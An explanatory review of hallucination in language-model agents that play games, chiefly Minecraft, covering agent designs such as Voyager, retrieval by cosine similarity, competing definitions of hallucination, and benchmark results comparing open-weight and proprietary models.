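# Hallucination in open-source language-model agents that play games, and retrieval as a remedy

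## How a language model plays a game

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Since about 2022, researchers have built many such agents for video games, especially Minecraft. These agents often fail because of hallucination, in which the model's output relies on something false, such as a recipe that is not in the game or a program function that does not exist. A popular remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, in which the agent fetches relevant text, such as the correct recipe, and adds it to the model's input before the model answers.

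A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects a token, appends it to the passage, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on a very large body of text. Researchers call the knowledge stored in these weights parametric knowledge. Any other information has to come from the prompt, the text that the user or the surrounding program supplies. In a game, this program describes the current situation in the prompt, turns the model's answer into moves, and writes the outcome into the next prompt.

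### Open-weight and proprietary models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Many papers call such models "open-source", although developers often release the weights without the training data. A user can run the model offline, keep the same version for years, and train it further. Users can reach a proprietary model only by sending prompts over the internet to its owner's service, which returns text. The owner can change or withdraw the model at any time, and outsiders usually do not know its internal design. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) makes this last point about GPT-4o, the OpenAI model behind its Minecraft agent.

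Open-weight models are not necessarily small, but those used in the game studies tend to be smaller than the proprietary ones. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters (another word for weights) and compares its agent with others that rely on "much larger" proprietary models such as GPT-4. At two bytes per parameter, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer graphics card. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters and need a server with several specialised processors. Owners of proprietary models seldom publish the models' sizes.

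Open-weight and proprietary models also differ in cost. Users of an open-weight model pay for hardware and electricity, whereas the owner of a proprietary model charges for every token of input and output. These charges add up for an agent, because each step requires a new description of the game. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents running Google DeepMind's proprietary Gemini 4 Argon played for 27 hours, until they defeated the game's final boss. They made roughly 24,000 model calls, with about 1.35 billion tokens of input and 16 million of output, which comes to about $520 at the introductory list price and $1,040 at the standard one. That is affordable for a single demonstration, but much less so for a game with thousands of players or a university group that wants to repeat every experiment a dozen times. This is a large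 part of the appeal of small open-weight models.

### Minecraft and its chains of items

In Minecraft, a player walks through a landscape of cubic blocks, breaks them to collect materials, and turns the materials into tools and buildings. The game generates a new landscape for each world. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) chose Minecraft for *MineDojo*, a collection of more than 3,000 agent tasks, because, unlike most games in AI research, it has no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. Researchers can therefore set almost any goal. The tasks range from surviving for a number of days to building a haunted house with a zombie inside, and a program can check success in about half of them directly from the state of the game.

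Players have also documented nearly everything about Minecraft on a wiki. Fan and colleagues collected 6,735 of its pages, including recipes for all crafted objects. This makes hallucination easier to study, because a researcher can check a model's recipe against the wiki and can also give the model the relevant page.

Minecraft is hard for a planner because most items require other items first. *MineRL* (2019), a dataset of recorded human play, describes it as "deeply hierarchical" for this reason. The table below shows one chain, from a tree to an iron pickaxe. The order and tools follow *VistaWise* (2025), which presents a Minecraft agent, and the pickaxe recipes match Miraheze's Minecraft wiki.

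| Step | Item | Made or collected from | Tool or station |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log | a tree | bare hands or an axe |
| 2 | Planks | 1 log gives 4 planks | none |
| 3 | Sticks | 2 planks give 4 sticks | none |
| 4 | Crafting table | 4 planks | none |
| 5 | Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| 6 | Cobblestone | stone blocks | wooden pickaxe |
| 7 | Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
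| 8 | Raw iron | iron ore, underground | stone pickaxe |
| 9 | Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| 10 | Iron ingot | 1 raw iron, plus fuel | furnace |
| 11 | Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |

Working backwards from the iron pickaxe gives the materials needed. The three pickaxes take six sticks, so the player has to use the stick recipe twice, which uses 4 planks. The crafting table takes another 4 and the wooden pickaxe 3. If the player burns one plank as fuel for each ingot, the total is 14 planks, which takes 4 logs. The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take 11 cobblestone. A player who tries to mine the iron with the wooden pickaxe gets nothing, and without a furnace the player is left with raw iron, which can't be used to craft a pickaxe.

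A dependency graph maps these requirements. Lee and colleagues write each edge as (*u*, *q*, *v*), meaning that obtaining item *v* takes *q* units of item *u*. The iron pickaxe therefore has two incoming edges, (iron ingot, 3, iron pickaxe) and (stick, 2, iron pickaxe). They assume the graph has no cycles, so an agent can trace the edges back from its goal until it reaches items with no requirements.

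### Planners, controllers and programs

Most language-model agents for Minecraft follow one of two designs. In the first, the language model is a planner that breaks the goal into named steps, and a separate controller carries out each step in the game. According to *MineEvolve* (2026), Minecraft agents have increasingly adopted this design.

The agent of Lee and colleagues traces its dependency graph back from the goal and lists the items it still lacks, with quantities. For each item, the language model picks one of three actions: mine, craft or smelt. The resulting short instructions, such as "smelt 3 iron ingots", go to the controller one at a time. After each, the agent learns only whether the step succeeded or failed. Other planners write out the whole plan themselves. *From Entity-Centric to Goal-Oriented Graphs* (2025) includes a plan for a diamond axe with about twenty numbered steps,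 each giving an action, an item and a quantity. The sixth step calls for 11 cobblestone, the exact amount needed for the stone pickaxe and the furnace.

The controller can be a neural network or ordinary code. Lee and colleagues used both STEVE-1, a network that follows short written instructions by operating the keyboard and mouse, and a set of hand-written programs. Both kinds of controller can fail. *WISE* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that a controller can reliably execute any step it receives, which is often wrong in large, sparse landscapes. If the only feedback is "failed", the planner may have asked for something impossible, or the controller may have got stuck in a lake.

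In the second design, the language model writes a program for each task, and the program moves the character. These programs usually use *Mineflayer*, PrismarineJS's open-source JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character. With it, a program can find blocks, track nearby creatures, walk, dig, craft, open chests and read the character's health. The library contains no strategy, so the program must specify what to do and in what order.

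Faldor and colleagues used this design for their four agents. Each agent wrote a short program, for example to walk to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. When the program ended, the agent received text listing the character's position, health and inventory, along with anything the program had found or the error that had stopped it, and then wrote the next program. Half of the programs ran for less than about 34 seconds. *MineNPC-Task* (2026) uses one model for both planning and programming. The model proposes a short plan, asks the human player for any necessary detail that is missing, and then writes Mineflayer code.

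The choice of design affects which mistakes a model can make. A planner that selects from three actions can still be wrong about the game, for instance about what an iron pickaxe requires. A model that writes programs can be wrong about the game and also about the library, because it has to produce the correct names and arguments of functions. (A less common third design uses neither named steps nor programs. In *MineExplorer* (2026), the model receives a sequence of images from the game and directly selects key presses and camera movements.)

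### One cycle of Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known agent that plays by writing programs, and many later agents borrow from it. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4, which was available only through OpenAI's service, and uses the cheaper GPT-3.5 for secondary tasks. Neither model's weights change, so the agent improves over time only through what it puts into its prompts.

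A cycle starts with GPT-4 choosing a task. Its prompt describes the character's situation, including its inventory, its health and the blocks within a 32-block distance, and lists the tasks it has completed and failed. The prompt also contains instructions to discover as many diverse things as possible overall, and to choose a next task that is new but not too hard. GPT-4 answers with a single phrase, such as "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe". GPT-3.5 also writes questions about the game and answers them, with or without a page from the wiki, to supply background.

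The agent then searches its skill library, a store of programs that worked before. GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving the task, and the agent uses this draft and any feedback from the game to find the five most relevant programs. The agent puts these in the prompt for the next call, in which GPT-4 writes the code. The prompt also lists functions that Wang and colleagues wrote on top of Mineflayer, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `smeltItem`. GPT-4 must first explain what went wrong in the previous attempt, if there was one, then lay out a plan and write a JavaScript function.

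When the program runs, two kinds of text come back. The ready-made functions post messages to the game's chat, for example that the character needs seven more iron ingots to make an iron chestplate. If the code is invalid, the JavaScript interpreter returns an error message.

A separate call to GPT-4 then judges whether the program achieved the task. This call includes the task and the character's current state, but not the program. In one example that Wang and colleagues put in its prompt, the task is to craft a wooden pickaxe, and the inventory holds a crafting table, six planks and four sticks. The correct verdict is failure because the inventory has no pickaxe, and the critique recommends crafting one from three planks and two sticks. The agent uses the critique, the chat messages and any errors in its next attempt. After four unsuccessful rounds, it adds the task to its list of failures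 and picks another task.

If the verdict is success, the program enters the skill library. GPT-3.5 summarises it in at most six sentences, and the agent files the program under that summary. Later programs can call it, so a function for crafting a pickaxe can use one for crafting planks. The verdict comes from a language model and can be mistaken, so the library may also contain programs that do not work.

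### How retrieval works

The procedure Voyager uses to find old programs works equally well for recipes, wiki pages or software documentation. Before any search, the developer splits the texts into entries, such as a single recipe, a paragraph or the description of one function. Short entries isolate a fact but can lose the context that explains it, while long ones add irrelevant material and use up space in the prompt.

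Next, an embedding model turns each entry into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. An embedding model is a neural network whose developers have trained it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. When the agent needs information, the same model turns its query into a vector *q*. The agent then compares *q* with the vector *d* of each entry. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

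$$\text{sim}(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert} = \frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Their lengths do not affect it. The agent ranks the entries by this value and copies the top *k* into the prompt. The developer chooses *k*, which is five in Voyager.

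Suppose a store holds three recipes and the query is "How do I make an iron pickaxe?" In practice, vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The query's vector is (2, 2, 1), whose length is 3, and the entries' vectors are below.

| Entry | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe: 3 iron ingots and 2 sticks, at a crafting table | (6, 3, 2) | 20 / (3 × 7) ≈ 0.95 |
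| Iron ingot: 1 raw iron and fuel, in a furnace | (2, 1, 2) | 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89 |
| Furnace: 8 cobblestone, at a crafting table | (0, 3, 4) | 10 / (3 × 5) ≈ 0.67 |

With *k* = 2, the agent adds the first two recipes to the prompt, above the question, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. The agent leaves out the furnace recipe, even though the player needs a furnace to make the ingots. The agent can send a second query for it, or the developer can raise *k* to 3. Otherwise the model must rely on its parametric knowledge for how much cobblestone the furnace requires.

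## What counts as hallucination when a model acts

If the prompt doesn't include the furnace recipe and the model writes that a furnace takes six cobblestone instead of eight, most researchers would now call the answer a hallucination. The term used to be narrower. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers who studied summaries later distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source text, from extrinsic ones, which add something that a reader cannot verify from the source, although it may be true.

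Once people began asking models questions without supplying a source, "hallucination" came to cover factual errors as well, and researchers no longer agreed on what it meant. Liu and colleagues give the example of a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This contradicts the passage but is true in the real world, so a researcher who works on summaries might count it as a hallucination, while one who works on factual questions might not.

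Their solution is to make researchers state in advance what counts as true. A reference world *W* sets out the possible states, the possible histories of the interaction and the rules. A view determines how much of this world the model can observe, and a conflict policy *P* determines which source prevails when two disagree. For an input *x*, a function then labels each claim *c* in the model's output:

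$$T_{W,P}(x, c) \in \{\text{true}, \text{false}, \text{unknown}\}$$

The output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count, so this definition is narrower than the older idea of extrinsic hallucination.

### Actions as claims

An action can rely on a false claim without stating it. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a web page has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", and an agent tries to click "Submit", which makes sense only if a "Submit" button exists. Similarly, an attempt to craft an iron pickaxe from two iron ingots and two sticks implies that this is the recipe, that the ingots and sticks are in the inventory, and that a crafting table is within reach. If any of this is false, the attempt fails, so nobody has to judge the model's answer by hand.

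The game's response is an imperfect test of a model's claims, however. If the game rejects an action without giving a reason, the rejection does not show which of the implied claims was false. The game can also accept an action that rests on a mistake. If a model's plan lists five ingots for an iron pickaxe, the agent mines more iron than it needs and still crafts the pickaxe successfully. Some claims are also hard to refute. For example, walking 500 blocks without finding a village does not prove that there is none nearby.

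A workable definition of hallucination in a game is an output that asserts or relies on something false about the game's rules, its programming interface or the current scene. This includes a false recipe, a call to a function that does not exist, and an agent's mistaken report that it has finished its task, which misdescribes the scene.

### Other definitions in use

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey, gives the broadest definition. It divides an agent's work into stages and names a type of hallucination for each. Reasoning hallucinations are plausible but flawed plans. Execution hallucinations occur when an agent chooses a tool that is irrelevant or does not exist, or fills in a tool's arguments incorrectly. Perception hallucinations are observations that don't match the agent's surroundings, and memorization hallucinations come from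 retrieving or updating stored information incorrectly. Communication hallucinations are inaccurate messages between agents.

This scheme is useful for locating the source of a mistake within an agent, but it is broad enough to cover most of the ways an agent can fail. Its eighteen causes include steps in the wrong order, tools that have changed since the model's training, and faulty sensors such as a camera with a distorted lens. Faulty sensors fit badly with the survey's own definition, under which agent hallucinations arise within the agent's "own cognitive processes".

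*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) defines hallucinations as actions unfaithful to the task instructions, the action history, or the agent's observations. Under this definition, an agent that understands its surroundings but ignores its instructions is hallucinating, whereas Liu and colleagues call this an instruction-following error. *AgentHallu* (2026) labels 693 records of agent runs using five categories and fourteen subcategories. Because these benchmarks classify hallucinations differently, their hallucination rates are not comparable.

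*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) used a more mechanical definition. Its agent carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, and wrote itself a short reflection after each failure. The first version of the paper counted a hallucination whenever the agent took the same action at least twice in a row and received the same observation each time. If the agent instead took more than 30 actions without success, the paper classed the failure as inefficient planning. By this count, hallucination caused about three times as many failures as inefficient planning in the runs without reflection.

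A program can apply this test without knowing anything about the household, but the test detects repetition. In one run, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picks up the mug at desk 1, which also has a lamp, and walks to desk 2, which has none. It then writes that it has found the lamp and tries twice to use it, but nothing happens either time. This is a hallucination, but it was already one at the first attempt, before the agent repeated anything. Shinn and colleagues describe this run inconsistently, calling it hallucination in their text and blaming inefficient planning in the caption. In another run, the agent has to heat a mug but examines the same stove burner four times, each time correctly learning that there is a pan on it. The test counts this as hallucination too, even though the agent has asserted nothing false. The test could also flag a Minecraft agent that checked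 a furnace twice while its iron was still smelting. The three-to-one ratio is therefore weak evidence about how often false claims cause failure.

The reflections can also preserve a false claim long after the model wrote it. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) use "hallucination" only for an error in a single output and call an error stored in memory "memory confabulation". They examined logs of a Reflexion agent that used GPT-3.5 on 134 ALFWorld tasks. In 16 of these, at least half the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections named the correct object. When the task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the task at the start of every attempt.

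When Dixit and colleagues erased the agent's memory before each attempt, it solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. Those two had previously taken seven and eight attempts. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so false memories cannot fully explain those failures. Their criterion is also crude, because a reflection can leave out the object's name without being false.

### HEAL and the absent washing machine

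*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured hallucination in two simulated households, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR, by comparing the objects in a model's output with those in the scene. The model receives a task in ordinary English and a list of the objects present, with each object's current and possible states. It answers with formal goals, for example that the washing machine should be on or that the soap should be inside it. The study did not carry out the resulting plans, so it measures false claims rather than failed tasks.

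Any object outside the scene, or any state outside the permitted ones, counts as a hallucination. The main measure, which comes from research on image captions, is the share of mentioned objects that are absent:

$$C_O = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$$

If the goals mention clothes, a basket and a washing machine, and the scene has no washing machine, *C*<sub>O</sub> is 1/3, or 33%. *C*<sub>O</sub> can be low despite a hallucination if a long answer also names many real objects. So Chakraborty and colleagues also report *P*<sub>O</sub>, the share of deliberately absent objects that appear in the output. When the task description mentioned extra objects, Gemma 2 9B had a *C*<sub>O</sub> of 27% but a *P*<sub>O</sub> of 81%.

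To provoke hallucinations, they took prompts from an existing benchmark and created mismatches between task and scene in four ways:

- **Distractor:** GPT-4o added up to three absent household objects to the task description, so that the clothes basket might now be "past the microwave".
- **Removed object:** they deleted an object that the task needs from the scene.
- **Synonym:** they renamed objects in the scene, so that a washing machine became a washer.
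- **Unrelated scene:** they replaced all the objects with those of another scene, which made the task impossible.

This gave 2,574 prompts, 1,596 of them for VirtualHome. The table below shows *C*<sub>O</sub> in VirtualHome for the twelve models, as a percentage. The first eight are open-weight. Gemini 2.5 Flash appears twice because Chakraborty and colleagues tested it with and without its reasoning mode. The two "R1" models are small ones that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1.

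| Model | Original prompt | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
| R1 Llama 8B | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 5.6 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.6 | 6.3 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 48.2 |
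| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 1.3 | 2.1 | 14.4 | 12.7 | 18.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |

Most models did well on the original prompts and much worse on the modified ones, especially when the whole scene was wrong. The open-weight models generally hallucinated more than the proprietary ones, but the gap depended on the type of mismatch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worse on synonyms than every open-weight model except R1 Llama 8B. Larger open-weight models were much better at ignoring distractors, but Llama 3.3 70B was no better than Llama 3 8B when a necessary object was missing.

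Reasoning before answering did not reliably reduce hallucination. It nearly doubled Gemini 2.5 Flash's hallucination rate in unrelated scenes, from 18.4% to 36.0%. The R1 models' written reasoning suggests one way this can happen. In several examples, the model writes that the scene contains no washing machine but that the task implies one, then adds it to the goals.

Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome, and no model exceeded 2% on the original prompts. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to simpler instructions. A BEHAVIOR task might ask the agent to place a modem under a table, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email requires the model to work out which objects it needs. But Gemma 2 9B still reached 73.1% in BEHAVIOR scenes unrelated to the task. In most conditions, false states were less common than false objects. An example of a false state is a chair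 that is "arranged" when the simulation has no such state.

Whether two of the four mismatches count as hallucinations depends on choices that another researcher could make differently. A model that writes "washing machine" for a "washer" has identified the right object but used a name that the simulation does not recognise. With distractors, the false information comes from the user. If an instruction says not to bump into a printer that isn't there, a model that sets the goal of not touching the printer is following the instruction. Its output counts as a hallucination only if the scene overrides the instruction when the two conflict. That rule is sensible for a robot or a game character, which has to act on what is there.

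Chakraborty and colleagues tried to reduce hallucination in three small open-weight models by asking them to revise their first answers. In one version they told the model only that its answer was inconsistent with the scene, and in the other they listed the absent objects by name. Listing the objects cut Gemma 2 9B's rate from 27.1% to 4.4% for distractors, but only from 52.6% to 38.2% in unrelated scenes. Qwen2.5 14B improved more, to 2.0% and 20.8%. Even after this explicit correction, the models still used absent objects. In a smaller experiment with distractors, three models that accept images hallucinated less when given the scene as both image and text than when given either alone. Qwen-VL 7B's *P*<sub>O</sub>, for example, was 32% with the image, 30% with the text and 24% with both.

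An answer without hallucinations can still be bad. When the scene is unrelated to the task, the right response is to refuse or return no goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash did this in 74% of its hallucination-free answers, and Llama 3.3 70B in only 19%. In the rest, the models set goals that used objects in the scene. For example, when the scene had no washing machine, one model set the goal of turning on the shower.

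All these models are now old. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones with questions about small grid-based game maps, and computed the right answers directly from the game state. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was in front of it, compared with 5.4% for the open-weight Kimi K2.6 and 22.4% for the smaller Qwen3 30B, also open-weight. Predicting what an action would cause was much harder, with error rates of 25.3%, 47.4% and 31.6% respectively. Recent proprietary models therefore rarely misreport what they can see, at least in simple worlds, but they still make many false predictions.

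### Errors that are not hallucinations

A model that answers "I don't know how to make a furnace" has made no false claim. The agent may still fail its task, but it can look up the recipe first. It has no reason to do that after a confident wrong answer. Hedged answers fall between these two cases. Liu and colleagues treat "70% likely" as a claim that a researcher can check, but leave a bare "likely" outside their definition.

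Plans with steps in the wrong order are harder to classify. If a plan puts smelting iron before making a furnace, the model may have wrongly treated smelting as possible without one, or it may have had every requirement right and misordered the steps. The first is a hallucination and the second a planning error, but both produce the same plan. A researcher can ask the model separately what smelting requires, and a correct answer suggests a planning error. Lin and colleagues don't make this distinction and class wrong order as a reasoning hallucination.

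Controller failures are not hallucinations either. A correct plan contains no false claim even if the character gets stuck, but a bare "failed" message doesn't show whether the plan or the controller was at fault. Malformed output, such as a missing bracket in a program or a paragraph where the agent expects a list, is a separate problem because the formatting mistake causes an error without asserting anything about the game.

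Misread images are the most disputed case. An agent that mistakes a distant pig for a cow makes a false claim about the scene, and *3D-VCD* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about three-dimensional scenes, counts misidentified objects as hallucinations. It attributes many of them to language priors, meaning that the model reports what usually appears in such a place instead of what is there. The paper characterises hallucination by how the model behaves when its perceptual input changes. This suggests a practical test, which is to check whether the agent still reports a cow once the pig is no longer in the image. If it does, the claim came from the model's expectations and is a hallucination; otherwise, the model misread real evidence. The difference matters for retrieval because looking up a page about cows does not make a blurred image clearer.

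The format of a scene described only in text can have a similar effect. *HalluWorld* presented the same game states either as a list of objects or as a map drawn in text characters. GLM-5, an open-weight model, gave false answers to 8.5% of questions with the list and 17.7% with the map. Some of a model's apparent tendency to hallucinate may therefore come from how the developer describes the game to it.

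### Versions, mods and scenes

HEAL counts any mention of an absent object as a hallucination. This suits a household, where the washing machine is either there or not, but it would not suit Minecraft, where most plans name items that the player has yet to make. Diamonds exist in Minecraft, so a plan to look for them contains nothing false, even if none are in the scene. A plan to craft a pickaxe from three diamonds in the player's inventory does contain something false if the inventory is empty. A researcher studying Minecraft therefore has to ask whether the output treats the item as already present.

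A correct guess is not a hallucination, even if the model had no good basis for it, because it contains no false claim. But one correct answer is not enough to tell whether the model knew or guessed. If it correctly answers once that a furnace takes eight cobblestone, then gives other numbers in the next nine attempts, its knowledge is clearly unreliable. Hallucination rates are therefore more informative when researchers sample several answers to each question.

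Suppose a model writes a recipe for a copper sword. Minecraft has had copper ore since 2021, but the standard game had no copper weapons or tools until Java Edition 1.21.9. The official changelog for that version lists a new copper sword, pickaxe, axe and other equipment, all made from copper ingots. According to PC Gamer's *After four long years, Mojang is finally making copper useful in Minecraft* (2025), the update was released on 30 September 2025. The claim that players can craft a copper sword is therefore false in version 1.21.8 and true in 1.21.9. A model whose training data ends before the update may now wrongly assert that copper swords do not exist.

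The update also made some true claims false. Six copper ingots used to make two copper trapdoors, and now four make one. The block once called "Chain" is now "Iron Chain". Reference material can go out of date just as a model can. The wiki pages that Fan and colleagues collected for MineDojo by 2022 predate these changes, so a researcher who used them to check answers about the current game would mark some correct answers as hallucinations.

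Whether a recipe is false can also depend on mods, which are changes to the game made by its players. PC Gamer notes that copper tools had been available in Java mods for some time before the official update. A model that gave a copper pickaxe recipe in 2024 may have been accurately reproducing one from a mod. That recipe was false in the standard game but would have been true on a server with the mod.

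Whether a statement about Minecraft is true depends on the version, the mods and the scene. Liu and colleagues recommend a "versioned" reference source for questions about the world at large. This is easy in a game, because a researcher can record the version and the mods once, at the start of an experiment. But the researcher has to record the scene again at every step, because a statement such as "There is a tree ten blocks to the north" stops being true when the agent cuts the tree down.

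## Invented facts about the game

Wang and colleagues report that Voyager sometimes set itself the task of crafting a copper sword or a copper chestplate, neither of which existed in the standard game in 2023. Its programs also tended to use cobblestone as furnace fuel, although cobblestone does not burn. In another example, it tried to craft an "acacia axe" from three acacia planks and two sticks. These materials make an axe, but the game calls it a wooden axe whichever tree the planks came from. When the program stopped with an error because no such item existed, GPT-4 changed the name and kept the recipe.

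These are all invented facts, meaning hallucinations about the game's rules. Wang and colleagues give them as examples but did not count how often such errors occurred. The examples come from GPT-4, a proprietary model. Other researchers have measured how often models make these errors by asking them for many recipes and checking the answers against the game.

### Scoring a model's recipes

Lee and colleagues score a model by comparing two dependency graphs. The true graph is *G*\* = (*V*\*, *E*\*), where *V*\* is the set of all items in the game and *E*\* is the set of edges (*u*, *q*, *v*) between them. The model's predictions form a second graph, *Ĝ*. For any item *v*, *R*(*v*, *G*) is the set of edges leading into *v* in graph *G*, which amounts to its full list of requirements. The accuracy of *Ĝ* is the number of real items whose requirements are identical in both graphs:

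$$N_{\text{true}}(\hat{G}) = \sum_{v \in V^*} \mathbb{1}\big[R(v, \hat{G}) = R(v, G^*)\big]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two lists match exactly and 0 otherwise. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues count only the 67 items that serve as goals and divide by 67, so the score is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a game has only four items and the player starts with some planks. A model makes the predictions below, in which the "wooden nail" is invented.

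| Item | True requirements | Model's prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planks | none | none | 1 |
| Stick | 2 planks | 2 planks | 1 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 planks, 1 wooden nail | 0 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, 1 crafting table | 3 planks, 2 sticks | 0 |

*N*<sub>true</sub> is 2, or 0.5 after dividing by four. The model loses one point for the missing crafting table and one for the nail. The nail has no row of its own because the sum covers only real items, so an invented item lowers the score only if the model lists it as a requirement for a real one. If the model had added a recipe for wooden nails but not required them for any real item, its score would have been 3.

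The measure is strict, since a recipe with one extra plank scores the same as a completely wrong one. But it can also make a model look better than it is. If the model had included the crafting table in the pickaxe recipe, the pickaxe would have scored 1. An agent following these predictions still could not have made the pickaxe, because it would have been searching for a nail to build the table.

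### What a small open-weight model gets wrong

Lee and colleagues examined Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the open-weight model their agent uses as its planner. They asked it for the requirements of each of the 67 goal items, from a bowl to a diamond chestplate. Whenever an answer mentioned an item that was not yet in the graph, they added the item and asked for its requirements too, which brought the graph to 75 items.

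| Result for the 75 items | Share |
|---|---|
| Correct requirements, ignoring quantities | 23% |
| Correct requirements and quantities | 8% |
| Prediction includes something unnecessary | 57% |
| Prediction omits something necessary | 57% |
| Item does not exist | 8% |
| Item depends on one that does not exist | 23% |

Ordinary mistakes about real items were far more common than invented items. The model added an unnecessary requirement for 57% of the items and left out a necessary one for 57%. At most 77% of the items had the wrong requirements, so at least 37% had both errors.

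About six of the graph's 75 items (8%) were invented. All 67 goals are real, so the invented items were among the eight that the model added. The invented items still put nearly a quarter of the graph out of reach, because recipes called for them directly or indirectly.

When the model gave a quantity, it was off by 2.05 units on average. The average signed error was −0.55, so its quantities were slightly too low overall. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because an agent that collects too little cannot craft the item.

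Lee and colleagues tested whether the model could correct these errors after a failure. They showed it the failed prediction, the inventory at the time and the verified recipes of similar items, then asked for new requirements. In one example, the model had predicted that an iron nugget takes one iron ore and a crafting table, when it actually comes from an iron ingot. The prompt showed that the attempt had failed even though the agent had two iron ore and a crafting table, and it included the correct recipe for an iron ingot. The model repeated its prediction. It also repeated its prediction that charcoal takes eight oak logs, again omitting the required furnace.

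The model did no better at correcting its choice of action. After it failed to obtain an iron nugget by mining, Lee and colleagues prompted it to explain the failure. It generated a hallucinated explanation that the agent had no iron ore or diamond ore, although the inventory in the prompt listed two iron ore. The next prompt included this explanation, and the model chose mining again.

These are selected examples, but the overall results agree with them. In two versions of the Minecraft experiment, an agent that asked the model to correct its recipes levelled off at about 0.4 accuracy, the same as an agent that never revised them. However, the game's feedback was only success or failure, while Voyager received an error message naming the nonexistent item.

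Self-correction worked much better in a simulated kitchen, where the same model had to find the right tool and command for each step of a recipe. An agent that used self-correction succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 9% for one that kept its original predictions. The difference between the two games may be due to the number of possible answers, but Lee and colleagues did not test this. The kitchen had six tools and nine commands, and each step needed only one tool, so wrong guesses left few alternatives. A Minecraft recipe can combine any of hundreds of items in different quantities.

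### Recipes as hypotheses

A partly wrong set of recipes can still be useful if the agent checks it. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this idea with DECKARD, an agent that treats a model's recipes as hypotheses to test in play. The model was Codex, a proprietary OpenAI model for writing code. Given two example entries, for a diamond and a diamond pickaxe, Codex wrote a Python dictionary with the requirements of 391 Minecraft items. The table shows how often Codex was right, for all the items and for the 37 involved in making tools.

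| Prediction | All 391 items | 37 tool items |
|---|---|---|
| Whether players collect or craft the item | 57% | 100% |
| Whether it needs a crafting table or furnace | 84% | 96% |
| Correct ingredients | 66% | 81% |
| Correct ingredients and quantities | 55% | 69% |

Codex's 55% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 8% are not directly comparable. The items and prompts were different, and Lee and colleagues count a crafting table or furnace as part of the requirements, while Nottingham and colleagues score it separately.

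Yu and Lu (2024) made a fairer comparison in *ADAM* by giving several models the same 754 questions about recipes in version 1.19. Each question asked only for the names of the ingredients, so "cobblestone" was a complete answer for a furnace. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly better than the open-weight ones, which included Llama 2. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer open-weight models may have narrowed the gap.

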